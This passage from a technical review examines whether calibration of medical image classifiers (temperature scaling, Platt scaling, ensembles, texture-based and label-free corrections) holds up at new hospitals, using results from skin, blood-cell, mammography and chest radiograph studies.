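Pınar and colleagues also compared the source-fitted temperatures with temperatures fitted on 961 separate images from Barcelona:

| Network | Source-fitted T | ECE in Barcelona, source-fitted T | ECE in Barcelona, local T |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.812 | 0.029 | 0.037 |
| Swin-T | 0.848 | 0.036 | 0.037 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.874 | 0.038 | 0.041 |
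| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.967 | 0.041 | 0.043 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.757 | 0.055 | 0.046 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.855 | 0.058 | 0.039 |

The local temperature gave a higher ECE than the source-fitted one for four of the six networks. Most of these increases are very small, and a temperature that minimizes the NLL need not minimize the ECE. Still, the source-fitted temperature did about as well as a local one for most of the networks, as expected if the temperature transfers. Pınar and colleagues conclude from the same numbers that temperature scaling "does not transfer", but their results fit better with the view that little miscalibration was left for a local temperature to correct.

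The study did not report the ECE of the unscaled networks in Barcelona, so it cannot show that the source-fitted temperatures improved calibration there. If a network scaled with a temperature below one was overconfident in Barcelona, the scaling had made it more overconfident.

The low ECEs also cover only the confidence of the predicted class. A dermatologist may care more about the probability of melanoma, which can be wrong even when that confidence is right on average. The mix of lesions changed considerably between the sites, which could easily distort the probabilities of individual classes. Ordinary moles made up 67% of the HAM10000 images but only 35% of those from Barcelona, and the Barcelona test set had no vascular lesions.

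It isn't clear why calibration held up better on skin images than on mammograms. Both skin collections come from specialist centres. The researchers corrected the colours of all images to reduce differences between cameras, and their calibration split was about four times as large as the one for chest radiographs. They did not test whether any of these factors affected calibration.

A study of blood cells shows roughly how low the ECE can be when only the patients change. Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, trained networks to recognise leukaemia cells in images from 73 patients and made all calibration decisions on those patients. On 1,867 images from 28 new patients, the calibrated EfficientNet-B0 had an average ECE of 0.033 and an AUC of 0.882. Albzour calls this an external test, but both groups of patients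 come from the same dataset, C-NMC 2019, so it isn't evidence of transfer between hospitals. The best skin lesion results are about as good, even though they involve a different hospital.

Outside imaging, *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results for a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. A temperature fitted at a Boston hospital lowered the model's ECE from 0.027 to 0.018 at a Swiss hospital, barely changed it at Stanford, and raised it from 0.029 to 0.036 across 208 US hospitals.

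### All results

In the imaging studies that report the ECE both with and without scaling, the ECE fell in all 14 tests with a temperature above 1.1, but in only one of the four with a temperature below one. This would be expected if classifiers tend to become overconfident at new hospitals, since any temperature above one lowers their confidence. A lower ECE does not mean that the fitted temperature was right for the new hospital. In the mammography study, Mammo-CLIP still had an ECE between 0.20 and 0.35 after scaling with a temperature of 2.11.

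Researchers can tell whether the remaining error comes from the source-fitted temperature only by comparing that temperature with one fitted to the target data. Of the four studies, only the one on skin lesions did so. The others don't show how much a better temperature would have helped, although a large improvement is unlikely in mammography, where the AUCs were near 0.5. The four studies also cover few classifiers compared with the 420 that Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained, whose results a later section discusses. The next section adds a blood-cell study with a change of scanner.

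The table lists every result for a source-fitted temperature in the four imaging studies. ECE values are best compared within a study, because the studies differ in number of bins, number of classes and test set size.

| Task and target | Network | T | AUC, source | AUC, target | Target ECE, unscaled | Target ECE, source-fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography, China | ResNet-50 | 1.38 | 0.867 | 0.568 | 0.182 | 0.172 |
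| Mammography, China | DINOv2 | 1.58 | 0.813 | 0.504 | 0.237 | 0.214 |
| Mammography, China | Mammo-FM | 1.70 | 0.846 | 0.561 | 0.309 | 0.278 |
| Mammography, China | Mammo-CLIP | 2.11 | 0.847 | 0.612 | 0.400 | 0.350 |
| Mammography, India | ResNet-50 | 1.38 | 0.867 | 0.547 | 0.246 | 0.237 |
| Mammography, India | DINOv2 | 1.58 | 0.813 | 0.565 | 0.374 | 0.335 |
| Mammography, India | Mammo-FM | 1.70 | 0.846 | 0.612 | 0.303 | 0.288 |
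| Mammography, India | Mammo-CLIP | 2.11 | 0.847 | 0.644 | 0.219 | 0.197 |
| Mammography, UK | ResNet-50 | 1.38 | 0.867 | 0.630 | 0.242 | 0.228 |
| Mammography, UK | DINOv2 | 1.58 | 0.813 | 0.618 | 0.445 | 0.410 |
| Mammography, UK | Mammo-FM | 1.70 | 0.846 | 0.681 | 0.355 | 0.335 |
| Mammography, UK | Mammo-CLIP | 2.11 | 0.847 | 0.669 | 0.350 | 0.335 |
| Retina, France | MedSigLIP | 1.11 | 0.985 | 0.915 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
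| Retina, France | RETFound | 1.02 | 0.984 | 0.697 | 0.084 | 0.086 |
| Retina, France | EfficientNet-B0 | 1.28 | 0.981 | 0.745 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| Pneumothorax, Boston | ResNet-50 | 0.805 | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| Pneumothorax, Boston | DenseNet-121 | 0.820 | 0.935 | 0.810 | 0.049 | 0.046 |
| Pleural effusion, Boston | ResNet-50 | 0.746 | 0.932 | 0.855 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| Pleural effusion, Boston | DenseNet-121 | 0.764 | 0.926 | 0.853 | 0.100 | 0.105 |
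| Skin lesions, Barcelona | ResNet-50 | 0.812 | 0.933 | 0.829 | Not reported | 0.029 |
| Skin lesions, Barcelona | Swin-T | 0.848 | 0.944 | 0.839 | Not reported | 0.036 |
| Skin lesions, Barcelona | ViT-B/16 | 0.874 | 0.936 | 0.818 | Not reported | 0.038 |
| Skin lesions, Barcelona | EfficientNet-B3 | 0.967 | 0.937 | 0.815 | Not reported | 0.041 |
| Skin lesions, Barcelona | ConvNeXt-T | 0.757 | 0.950 | 0.840 | Not reported | 0.055 |
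| Skin lesions, Barcelona | DenseNet-121 | 0.855 | 0.937 | 0.802 | Not reported | 0.058 |

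## Refitting with labelled images from the new hospital

*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) compared source-fitted and target-fitted temperatures on microscope images of white blood cells. Across three datasets from other laboratories, the average ECE was 0.348 without scaling, 0.315 with the source-fitted temperature and 0.070 with an oracle temperature fitted using all the target labels. In a separate run, 32 labelled target images were enough to come close to the oracle. The studies of mammograms, retinal photographs and chest radiographs did not test how much better a locally fitted temperature would have worked.

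### Blood cells from three other laboratories

Sharma and Tapadiva used 15 frozen encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called features. Some were pretrained on blood cells, some on tissue slides and others on everyday images. Sharma and Tapadiva trained a linear classifier on top of each encoder to recognise five types of white blood cell: neutrophils, lymphocytes, monocytes, eosinophils and basophils.

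The source was the Acevedo dataset, with 10,298 images from a CellaVision scanner. The classifier was trained on 70% of these images, and the other 30% were used both to test it and to fit its temperature. The targets were MLL23, from a Metafer scanner; Matek, from an M8 scanner; and Raabin, photographed with a smartphone and an Olympus microscope. The table gives averages over all encoders, and the last three rows also average over all targets. The Brier score here sums over the five classes.

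| Images and temperature | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, unscaled | 0.004 | 0.031 | 0.013 |
| Target, unscaled | 0.348 | 3.200 | 0.783 |
| Target, source-fitted T | 0.315 | 2.515 | 0.750 |
| Target, oracle T | 0.070 | 1.205 | 0.597 |

Assigning each of the five cell types a 20% probability would give an NLL of 1.609. The classifiers did much worse than that on average with the source-fitted temperature, but better with the oracle temperature.

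According to Sharma and Tapadiva, the source-fitted temperatures were close to one because the classifiers were already nearly calibrated at the source. The temperatures were probably somewhat higher, because the NLL fell from 3.200 to 2.515 and a temperature T above one can't reduce it by more than a factor of T. They must therefore have averaged roughly 1.27 or more. By the same reasoning, the oracle temperatures must have averaged at least about 2.6.

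They then fitted the temperature on a few labelled target images and tested it on the rest. The results obtained without target labels differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate run.

| Labelled target images | ECE | Excess over oracle |
|---|---|---|
| None, unscaled | 0.351 | 0.277 |
| None, source-fitted T | 0.308 | 0.234 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.091 |
| 8 | 0.124 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 0.100 | 0.026 |
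| 32 | 0.088 | 0.014 |
| 64 | 0.081 | 0.007 |
| All (oracle) | 0.074 | 0 |

Even four labels removed more than half of the error, but the error was so large that even a rough correction would have helped. The datasets don't consistently identify patients, so Sharma and Tapadiva split them by image. Cells from one patient could therefore be in both the labelled and the test images, which would make a small labelled set look more useful than it would be for new patients. The task is also simpler than a real laboratory's, which includes immature and abnormal cells.

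### Correcting the features without labels

The same study tested a correction that needs no target labels. The source classifier standardises each feature by subtracting its source average and dividing by its source standard deviation. A new scanner can shift the feature averages. Using the target's averages instead could correct for this, but they also depend on which cells are common there.

Suppose a feature averages 3 in neutrophils and 1 in each of the other four cell types. If all five types are equally common, its overall average is 1.4. In a sample with 80% neutrophils, the average is 2.6, even on the same scanner. Subtracting 2.6 instead of 1.4 makes every cell look less like a neutrophil.

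Sharma and Tapadiva's method, class-balanced re-standardisation, reduces this problem in three steps:

1. Classify the unlabelled target cells with the source classifier.
2. Average each feature within each predicted type, then average the five results with equal weight.
3. Standardise the target features with this balanced average and the typical spread within a predicted type, and classify the cells again.

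This lowered the ECE from 0.348 to 0.290, and adding the source-fitted temperature lowered it further to 0.254. The combination improved 43 of the 45 pairs of encoder and target. The NLL was still 1.772, which is worse than assigning every cell type a probability of 20%. One reason may be that the method relies on the source classifier's predictions, which are often wrong at the target.

Correcting for the mix of cell types did not help. Sharma and Tapadiva tried black-box shift estimation, which estimates how common each cell type is at the target from the classifier's predictions there and its pattern of errors at the source, then reweights the probabilities to match. They tested it on the three targets with six mixes of cells each. In all 18 cases it lowered macro-F1, a measure of classification performance that gives each cell type equal weight. The average drop was 0.035.

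The method assumes that cells of each type produce the same predictions at both sites, which was not true here because of the scanners. On MLL23, one encoder's classifier labelled 57% of lymphocytes as neutrophils and only 16% correctly. If such errors inflate the estimated share of neutrophils, the correction raises the probability of neutrophils even further. Macro-F1 also penalises any correction that favours common cells at the expense of rare ones, even if overall accuracy improves. Because the comparison used macro-F1, it doesn't show how the correction affected the ECE.

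### Why a few labels can be enough

To fit a temperature, a hospital has to estimate only one number. In the earlier example with logits of one size, the fitted temperature makes the confidence equal to the accuracy on the labelled images. If the true accuracy is 80% but the classifier gets 27 of 32 labelled images right, the new confidence is 84.4%, or 4.4 points too high. By the earlier formula for the noise in a bin, the average error is about 0.32/√n:

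| Labelled images | Expected error after fitting |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.080 |
| 32 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 0.032 |
| 400 | 0.016 |

Halving the error takes four times as many labels. In the blood-cell study, the excess ECE over the oracle fell faster, roughly halving each time the number of labels doubled. This is probably because real logits vary in size, so even the best single temperature leaves some scores too high and others too low. Changing that temperature slightly makes some of these errors larger and others smaller, which has little effect on the ECE.

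Whether refitting is worthwhile depends on how far off the source-fitted temperature is. In this model, if it is off by 15 points, a temperature fitted on 16 local labels does better on average. If it is off by 3 points, the hospital needs about 114 labels before the local temperature does better on average. This fits the skin lesion results from Barcelona, where source-fitted temperatures left little error and local ones often brought no improvement.

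When the classifier is accurate, a small sample may also contain no errors, and the fit then pushes the temperature towards zero. A classifier with a true accuracy of 95% has a 19% chance of classifying all 32 labelled images correctly. The blood-cell classifiers made many errors at the targets, so a sample of 32 with no errors would have been rare.

John Platt's original version of Platt scaling prevents a perfect score on a small sample from leading to extreme probabilities. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2012) describes the method. With N₊ diseased and N₋ healthy images, the fit aims for a probability of (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) on diseased images and 1/(N₋ + 2) on healthy ones, instead of 1 and 0. For 2 diseased and 30 healthy images, these targets are 75% and 3.1%. The same targets also work for fitting the temperature of a two-class classifier.

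The simulations by Roelofs and colleagues suggest that checking the new temperature takes far more labels than fitting it. *External validation of clinical prediction models* calculates that estimating the calibration slope precisely would take 2,141 patients, 471 of them with the outcome, if the true slope were 0.9, and 1,900 patients if it were 0.8. A hospital with 32 labels can probably improve a badly wrong temperature, but 32 are too few to confirm that the result is well calibrated.

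### Rare diseases and several images per patient

If 2% of screening images show cancer, there is a 52% chance that a random sample of 32 contains none. The hospital could still fit a temperature to such a sample, but the result would depend entirely on images without cancer.

Even larger samples contain less information when the disease is rare. If a hospital estimates the rate of disease among n images with the same score, the standard error of the log-odds is 1/√(n × p(1 − p)), where p is the true rate. With 400 images and a rate of 20%, the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 24%. With a rate of 2%, it runs from about 1% to 4%, so the upper end is about four times the lower. At that rate, the hospital would need about 3,300 images to estimate the log-odds as precisely as it could with 400 images at a rate of 20%.

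*External validation of inpatient neonatal mortality prediction models in high-mortality settings* cites a common rule of thumb that a model should be tested on at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without. At the 5.9% pneumothorax rate in the Boston test set, the new hospital would have to label about 1,700 randomly chosen radiographs to find 100 with pneumothorax. It can label fewer by searching its records for confirmed cases and adding a sample of healthy patients. If it selects patients by diagnosis alone, it can then apply the earlier correction for prevalence.

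The design effect from earlier also raises the number of labels needed when each patient contributes several images. With m images per patient and a correlation r between their errors, n images are worth about n/[1 + (m − 1)r] independent ones. Suppose a technician labels eight cells from each of four patients and the correlation is 0.3. These 32 cells are worth about 10 independent ones, and the expected error in the earlier model rises from 0.056 to 0.10. Labelling more cells from the same four patients hardly helps, because they can never be worth more than about 13 independent cells (4/0.3). The technician would do better to label a few cells from each of many patients.

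Small hospitals may struggle to collect enough cases even when the labels are free. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a score that predicts unplanned readmission from patient records. Under statistical guidelines, one small hospital in Tennessee needed 16,461 local cases and another needed 15,299, but they had 3,187 and 905. Platt scaling on these cases moved calibration closer to the ideal, but the results varied more than with the main hospital's correction. Pooling the data from all three hospitals didn't solve the problem, because the main hospital supplied 88% to 97% of the cases each year and the pooled correction was nearly the same as the main hospital's.

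These guidelines call for much more data than the blood-cell results suggest is necessary, because they are meant for precisely correcting a score that may already be roughly right. The blood-cell classifiers needed a large correction, so even an imprecise one helped.

### Which correction to fit

A more flexible correction can fix more kinds of error, but it needs more labels. The label counts below are rough guides that assume a common disease and one image per patient.

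| Correction | Numbers to fit | What it can repair | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 | Logits too large or too small by the same factor | Tens if the error is large, hundreds if it is small |
| Platt scaling (two classes) | 2 | The same, plus a constant shift, such as one from a change in prevalence | About a hundred or more, with enough of both classes |
| Separate slope and constant for each class | 2K for K classes | Different errors in different classes | Hundreds or more, with enough of every class |
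| Isotonic regression | As many steps as the data support | Any error that leaves the ranking correct | Often a thousand or more |

If a correction has the right form, a standard approximation is that fitting k parameters on n labelled images raises the expected NLL on new images by about k/(2n), compared with using the best possible parameter values. With 32 labelled images, fitting the second parameter in Platt scaling therefore adds about 0.016 to the expected NLL.

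If the hospital needs a constant, fitting one can lower the NLL by much more than the added estimation error raises it. In the earlier example where prevalence fell from 40% to 16%, the best temperature alone gave an NLL of 0.470, while the correct slope and constant gave 0.375. This reduction of 0.095 is about six times the increase from estimation error. If the logits have only been stretched, the constant brings no gain, but the increase is still small. Platt scaling is therefore usually the better choice for two classes, provided the labelled images include enough patients with the disease. A hospital that knows its prevalence may be able to set the constant without labels and use its labels for the temperature alone.

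Overfitting grows quickly with the number of classes in matrix scaling, the most flexible linear correction, which lets every logit affect every class and fits K(K + 1) numbers for K classes. With seven types of skin lesion that is 56 numbers, of which 48 affect the probabilities. Fitting them on 200 images would add about 0.12 to the NLL, compared with 0.0025 for a temperature. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) reduce this overfitting with penalties that discourage large departures from a simpler correction, and report substantial gains over the usual versions. Mattei and Loureiro are more cautious about the same line of work, concluding that a carefully penalised matrix can be competitive with a single temperature.

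Separate corrections for each class can also change which diagnosis ranks highest. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, applied a skin classifier to patients from 22 clinics around San Francisco. They used 20% of the cases to fit temperatures for 11 categories of skin condition and tested the result on the rest. The share of cases in which the correct diagnosis was among the top three rose from 72.6% to 76.8% on clinicians' photographs and from 69.7% to 77.8% on patients' own. A single temperature could not have changed these figures. Because they measure accuracy, they don't establish that the probabilities became better calibrated.

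Isotonic regression makes the fewest assumptions. It sorts the labelled images by score and finds the best-fitting curve that never falls, which consists of flat steps. Every image on a step gets that step's observed rate of disease as its probability. These probabilities can be badly wrong at the ends of the range. If the ten lowest-scoring images all come from healthy patients, the method gives every patient with a similarly low score a 0% probability of disease. Yet ten patients with a true risk of 5% would all be healthy about 60% of the time.

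Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared isotonic regression with Platt scaling on eight two-class problems, using between 32 and 8,192 calibration cases. Platt scaling did better with fewer than about 2,000 cases. Their classifiers were boosted decision trees, whose errors followed the S-shaped curve that Platt scaling fits, so isotonic regression could overtake it with fewer cases on other classifiers. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) found the opposite with only tens of labels and very rare classes. But it used the calibrated scores to estimate a classifier's overall performance, and a method can work for that without giving each patient a reliable probability.

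Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison, *CalArena*, with nearly 2,000 experiments, mostly on tabular data but also on breast, chest, skin and retinal images. Smooth corrections generally beat those that sort scores into bins. The team fitted and tested each correction on the same dataset, so the results are most relevant to a hospital that has its own labels.

*MVC-Bench* (2026) also provides evidence against choosing a correction by its source ECE. It ranked seven calibration methods by their ECE on familiar images and again on images from other sites, for eight models that process both images and text. On retinal photographs, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated or negatively correlated for most of the models.

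### Refitting with 163 chest radiographs in Bangladesh

A study of pneumonia in children shows how well Platt scaling can work with a modest number of labels. Nazim-E-Alam (2026), in *Cross-dataset transportability of pediatric chest X-ray deep learning across three countries*, developed and tested a classifier on 5,824 radiographs from Guangzhou in China, then applied it unchanged to 3,257 from Bangladesh and 1,077 from Vietnam. The classifier combined three DenseNet-121 networks and used a temperature and decision threshold set on the Guangzhou data.

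| Test images | AUC | Sensitivity at the Guangzhou threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou | 0.976 | 95.1% |
| Bangladesh | 0.798 | 6.2% |
| Vietnam | 0.742 | 0% |

In Bangladesh, the classifier still ranked patients moderately well but missed nearly all the pneumonia. The ECE there was 0.258, according to *Pediatric CXR Model Ranks Abroad, Frozen Threshold Barely Fires*, a summary of the study by the imaging company PYCAD. The classifier missed so many cases partly because its threshold required a score above 0.9999. A lower threshold, also chosen with Guangzhou data, raised sensitivity to 69.0% in Bangladesh but only to 15.9% in Vietnam.

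Nazim-E-Alam then refitted the scores with Platt scaling on 163 labelled radiographs from Bangladesh, 5% of the collection, and tested the result on 2,606 others. Sensitivity rose to 88.3%, but specificity was only 47.9%, and the classifier raised an alert for 78.5% of the children. Repeating the fit 200 times with 163 labels confirmed the gain in sensitivity, but specificity varied substantially between fits.

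These figures imply that about 73% of the test radiographs showed pneumonia. At that prevalence, 82% of the alerts were correct, but about 40% of the children without an alert also had pneumonia. At a hospital where 10% of the radiographs show pneumonia, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 47 false alerts per 100 children, and 16% of alerts would be correct.

The AUC stayed the same because Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps patients in the same order. Nazim-E-Alam could therefore have reached the same sensitivity and specificity by lowering the threshold on the old scores. The refit is also meant to make the probabilities more accurate, which sensitivity and specificity do not measure.

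### What refitting cannot restore

Correcting the scores cannot restore any ability to tell patients apart that the classifier has lost, however many labelled images the hospital uses.

Under the bell-curve model from earlier, with equal numbers of children with and without pneumonia, a perfectly calibrated classifier with the Guangzhou AUC of 0.976 would give a typical child with pneumonia a 98% probability of having it. With the Bangladesh AUC of 0.798, the probability would be 67%. Both probabilities would be calibrated, but the second is much less useful to a doctor. The blood-cell classifiers had the same problem, with a Brier score of 0.597 even at the oracle temperature, compared with 0.013 at the source.

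To improve the ranking, the hospital has to change the classifier itself. Similarly, *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, notes that adjusting a clinical prediction model's overall intercept or slope may not be enough when the link between a predictor and the outcome differs between sites. Researchers may have to re-estimate the individual effects. An image classifier may have learned features with no medical meaning. According to PYCAD, the pneumonia classifier had an AUC of 0.719 in Bangladesh on images showing only the background.

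Retraining with local images can help, but the choice of images matters. In Nazim-E-Alam's study, retraining the last block of the network with 326 labels gave no better AUC than Platt scaling. Rikhye and colleagues had more success by retraining only the final layer of their skin classifier and favouring local cases of conditions that were uncommon in the original training data. The correct diagnosis was then among the top three in 84.8% of cases with clinicians' photographs and 83.4% with patients' own, compared with 76.8% and 77.8% from adjusting the scores. When they instead added randomly chosen local cases and retrained the whole network, the figures were 74.2% and 77.1%.

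## Adjusting calibration without labels from the new hospital

A hospital may want to correct a classifier's confidence before anyone has labelled local images. The developer can fit the temperature at the source in a way meant to work better elsewhere, or the hospital can use its own unlabelled images. Those images show how its scanner and scores differ from the source's, but not how often the classifier is right. The earlier corrections for a known prevalence and for shifted features in the blood-cell study also needed no labels.

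### Adding unrelated images to the calibration split

The broadest evidence on the first option comes from the 420 models that Roschewitz and colleagues trained. They compared ten ways of correcting the scores after training, on eight tasks. Four of the tasks were medical:

| Task | Source | Calibration images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast density on mammograms, 4 classes | One scanner model | 43,055 | Five other scanner models and a second image type |
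| Chest radiographs, disease or no finding | CheXpert | 23,086 | MIMIC-CXR |
| Diabetic retinopathy, 5 grades | EyePACS, US | 10,715 | Messidor, France, and APTOS, India |
| Tumour in lymph node slides | Three hospitals | 30,244 | Two other hospitals |

The most effective change for single networks was adding photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the calibration split. The researchers labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to every class, or 50% for each in a two-class task. They fitted the temperature on the source images and the textures together. About one texture for every ten source images gave a good compromise between calibration on source data and on shifted data for most tasks.

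Methods that used textures had the best calibration on the shifted test sets in all eight tasks, by both ECE and Brier score. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as energy-based calibration, a newer method that sets a separate temperature for each image. Once the methods used textures, the differences between them were not statistically significant.

The textures often made calibration at the source worse. This trade-off appeared on the retinal photographs, lymph node slides and chest radiographs, sometimes with a substantially higher source ECE. The paper charts the medical results without listing the values, so the direction of these effects is clearer than their size.

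### Why textures raise the temperature

The slope from the earlier derivation explains the effect. For a source image, the slope of the loss is the expected logit minus the logit of the correct class. A texture has no correct class, so the plain average of its logits takes that place:

slope for a texture = expected logit − average logit

The expected logit gives more weight to larger logits, so it is above the plain average unless all the logits are equal. The slope is therefore positive at every temperature, and every texture pushes T up by an amount that depends on how large the network's logits are on textures.

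Take the earlier classifier with logits of size 4, which is right on 95% of source images and 80% of target images. Suppose the developer adds 10 textures to 100 source images:

| Logits on textures | Fitted T | Confidence | Error at source | Error at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No textures | 1.36 | 95.0% | None | 15.0 points too high |
| Size 2 | 1.50 | 93.5% | 1.5 points too low | 13.5 points too high |
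| Size 4 | 1.74 | 90.9% | 4.1 points too low | 10.9 points too high |
| Size 8 | 2.25 | 85.6% | 9.4 points too low | 5.6 points too high |

This calculation does not depend on the target hospital. The method assumes that the classifier will be overconfident there and uses the textures to decide by how much. The assumption is often right, since most of the classifiers in the earlier transfer studies were overconfident at the new site. But if this classifier kept its 95% accuracy at the target, using the textures would create the same calibration error there as at the source. The skin lesion networks that stayed nearly calibrated in Barcelona would have had little to gain from the method.

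Raising the temperature also can't correct for a change in prevalence, which requires adding a constant to the logits. Prevalence changed in both the chest radiograph and retinal tasks, so some of the remaining error there probably needs a different correction.

Another method in the comparison, density-aware calibration, adjusts each image's temperature based on how far its features are from those of familiar images. It improved calibration substantially on the mammograms, had little effect on the chest radiographs, and worsened calibration on the shifted lymph node slides when combined with two of the other methods.

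Developers can also make a network less confident during training, with label smoothing or with entropy regularisation, which penalises very confident predictions. Without any correction after training, networks trained with both had the lowest ECE on shifted images in seven of the eight tasks. Neither technique worked as consistently alone. When networks were also corrected after training, the choice of training method made no consistent difference.

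### Averaging several networks

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three networks were better calibrated on shifted images than single networks, with every correction they tried. Fitting a temperature for each network before averaging gave better calibration on shifted images, while fitting one temperature after averaging usually gave better calibration at the source.

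An idealised example suggests why. Suppose each of three networks has 80% confidence on every image, is right 80% of the time at the source and 65% at the target, and errs independently of the others. The ensemble's confidence is 80% when all three agree and (80 + 80 + 20)/3 = 60% when one disagrees.

| Method | Source: confidence / accuracy | Target: confidence / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One calibrated network | 80% / 80% | 80% / 65% |
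| Calibrate, then average | 70% / 90% | 66% / 72% |
| Average, then calibrate | 89% / 90% | 85% / 72% |

Averaging makes the ensemble underconfident at the source hospital, because its confidence falls while its accuracy rises. At the target hospital, this roughly offsets the overconfidence of the individual networks. Fitting another temperature after averaging (here T = 0.31) removes the underconfidence at the source but leaves the ensemble 13 points overconfident at the target. Real networks tend to make the same errors, so the effect is smaller in practice.

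The example may also explain why adding textures often made ensembles worse on the shifted retinal photographs, mammograms and lymph node slides, and even more so at the source. If averaging has already lowered confidence enough, raising T lowers it too far.

Albzour and Lam point out that calibrating the networks before averaging their probabilities can change the ensemble's prediction. Suppose three networks give probabilities of disease of 90%, 30% and 25%. The average is 48%, so the ensemble predicts no disease. If calibration gives the second and third networks a temperature of 3, their probabilities become 43% and 41%, the average rises to 58%, and the prediction changes to disease. A developer who calibrates this way has to check the accuracy again.

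Ensembles of networks initialized from large pretrained models, with each network calibrated before averaging, gave the best results in the comparison. Single networks also benefited from pretraining, and a test with networks of different sizes indicated that the pretraining itself was responsible. However, pretraining is not guaranteed to help at a particular hospital, as the earlier results for DINOv2 on mammograms showed.

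### Fitting the temperature on several hospitals

A developer with labelled images from several hospitals can pool them and fit one temperature. In the example with logits of size 4, suppose the classifier is right on 95%, 90% and 80% of the images at three hospitals of equal size. The pooled accuracy is 88.3%, which gives T = 1.98. At a fourth hospital where the accuracy is 85%, the confidence would be 3.3 points too high, compared with 10 points if the developer had fitted the temperature at the first hospital alone. At a hospital where the accuracy is 70%, the confidence from the pooled temperature would be 18.3 points too high.

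Pooling assumes that the next hospital resembles the average of the known ones. Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021) relaxed this assumption in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*. They grouped calibration images with similar features, whichever collection they came from, and fitted a temperature for each group. A new image gets the temperature of the nearest group. If portable chest radiographs formed one group, a hospital that takes mostly portable radiographs would mostly use that group's temperature. On photographs and drawings of everyday objects, the method lowered the ECE by 8.86 percentage points compared with earlier methods that used unlabelled target images.

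Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, considered 20 hospitals that share a classifier and a 21st that is about to start using it. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a separate temperature for each known hospital.
2. Give every calibration image its hospital's temperature as a label, and fit a linear regression that predicts this temperature from the image's features.
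3. For each new image, predict a temperature from its features and divide the logits by it.

Their test closest to medicine used fluorescence microscopy images of cells from different laboratory experiments. They calibrated on four experiments and tested on 14 others. For a ResNet-50, the average ECE was 0.262 without scaling, 0.138 with one pooled temperature and 0.053 with predicted temperatures. Two other networks showed a similar pattern. Across all their datasets, predicted temperatures did better than a pooled temperature in more than half of the new settings and slightly worse in the rest.

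Both methods assume that images with similar features need similar temperatures at every hospital. If a new hospital's images resemble those from the known hospitals but its doctors apply a different diagnostic standard, the methods would give it the wrong temperature. They might also give the wrong temperature to a hospital with an unfamiliar scanner, because the regression would have to extrapolate. Yu and colleagues prove a bound on the error at a new site, and this bound grows with the distance between the site's images and the closest mixture of the known sites. Roschewitz and colleagues consider it "highly impractical" to require calibration data from several sites that reliably capture later shifts.

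Temperatures that vary between images can also change the AUC, which ordinary temperature scaling leaves unchanged, because they can change how patients are ranked. Each image still keeps its predicted class.

### Distorting the images

A developer with data from only one hospital can distort its images to imitate those from other hospitals. The original labels still apply, because blurring a radiograph doesn't change the diagnosis. In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) fitted a temperature at each of several levels of distortion. For a new set of unlabelled images, they calculated the model's average confidence and used the temperature from the level with the closest average. In a second version, they fitted one temperature on all levels together, which requires no images from the target dataset.

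Suppose the classifier's average confidence is 95%, 90% and 84% at three levels of blur, with fitted temperatures of 1.4, 1.7 and 2.1. A hospital where its average confidence is 85% would use 2.1. This works if the new scanner lowers accuracy about as much as a blur that lowers confidence by the same amount. If the scanner lowers accuracy but leaves confidence at 95%, the hospital would use 1.4 and the classifier would remain overconfident. Salvador and colleagues tested the method on everyday images, where artificial distortions often resemble the shift more closely than they would resemble a shift between two hospitals.

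Distortions can also help after the temperature is fitted. For the 2023 paper *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration*, Hekler, Brinker and Buettner trained nine networks to distinguish melanomas from moles on images from Vienna, Queensland and Barcelona. They made four slightly altered copies of each test image, for example by rotating or brightening it, and averaged the logits of all five versions. They then applied the correction fitted on the source data. If small alterations change a network's prediction, the logits partly cancel and its confidence falls for that image specifically.

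The averaging lowered the Brier score and the NLL on images from hospitals in New York and Sydney. Some of the improvement may come from better accuracy. On held-out images from the source hospitals, averaging raised accuracy from 85.1% to 86.9% and improved the Brier score, but the ECE rose from 0.027 to 0.033.

For one network, a ResNet-34, the researchers also counted how many of the 830 New York predictions had a confidence above 95%:

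| Method | Predictions above 95% confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 666 | 74.3% |
| Source-fitted temperature | 130 | 83.8% |
| Source-fitted temperature and averaged copies | 119 | 85.7% |

About 74% of the New York images showed moles, so the network's unscaled "95%" predictions were hardly more accurate than calling every image a mole. The temperature fitted on the source data removed most of this overconfidence, and the averaged copies reduced it further by a smaller amount. The accuracy of the remaining predictions was still at least 9 percentage points below their confidence.

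### Weighting source images by their resemblance to the target's

The oldest approach to using unlabelled target images is importance weighting. It fits the temperature on source labels but gives more weight to source images that resemble the target's:

1. Mix unlabelled source and target images, and train a second classifier, called a discriminator, to predict which hospital each image came from.
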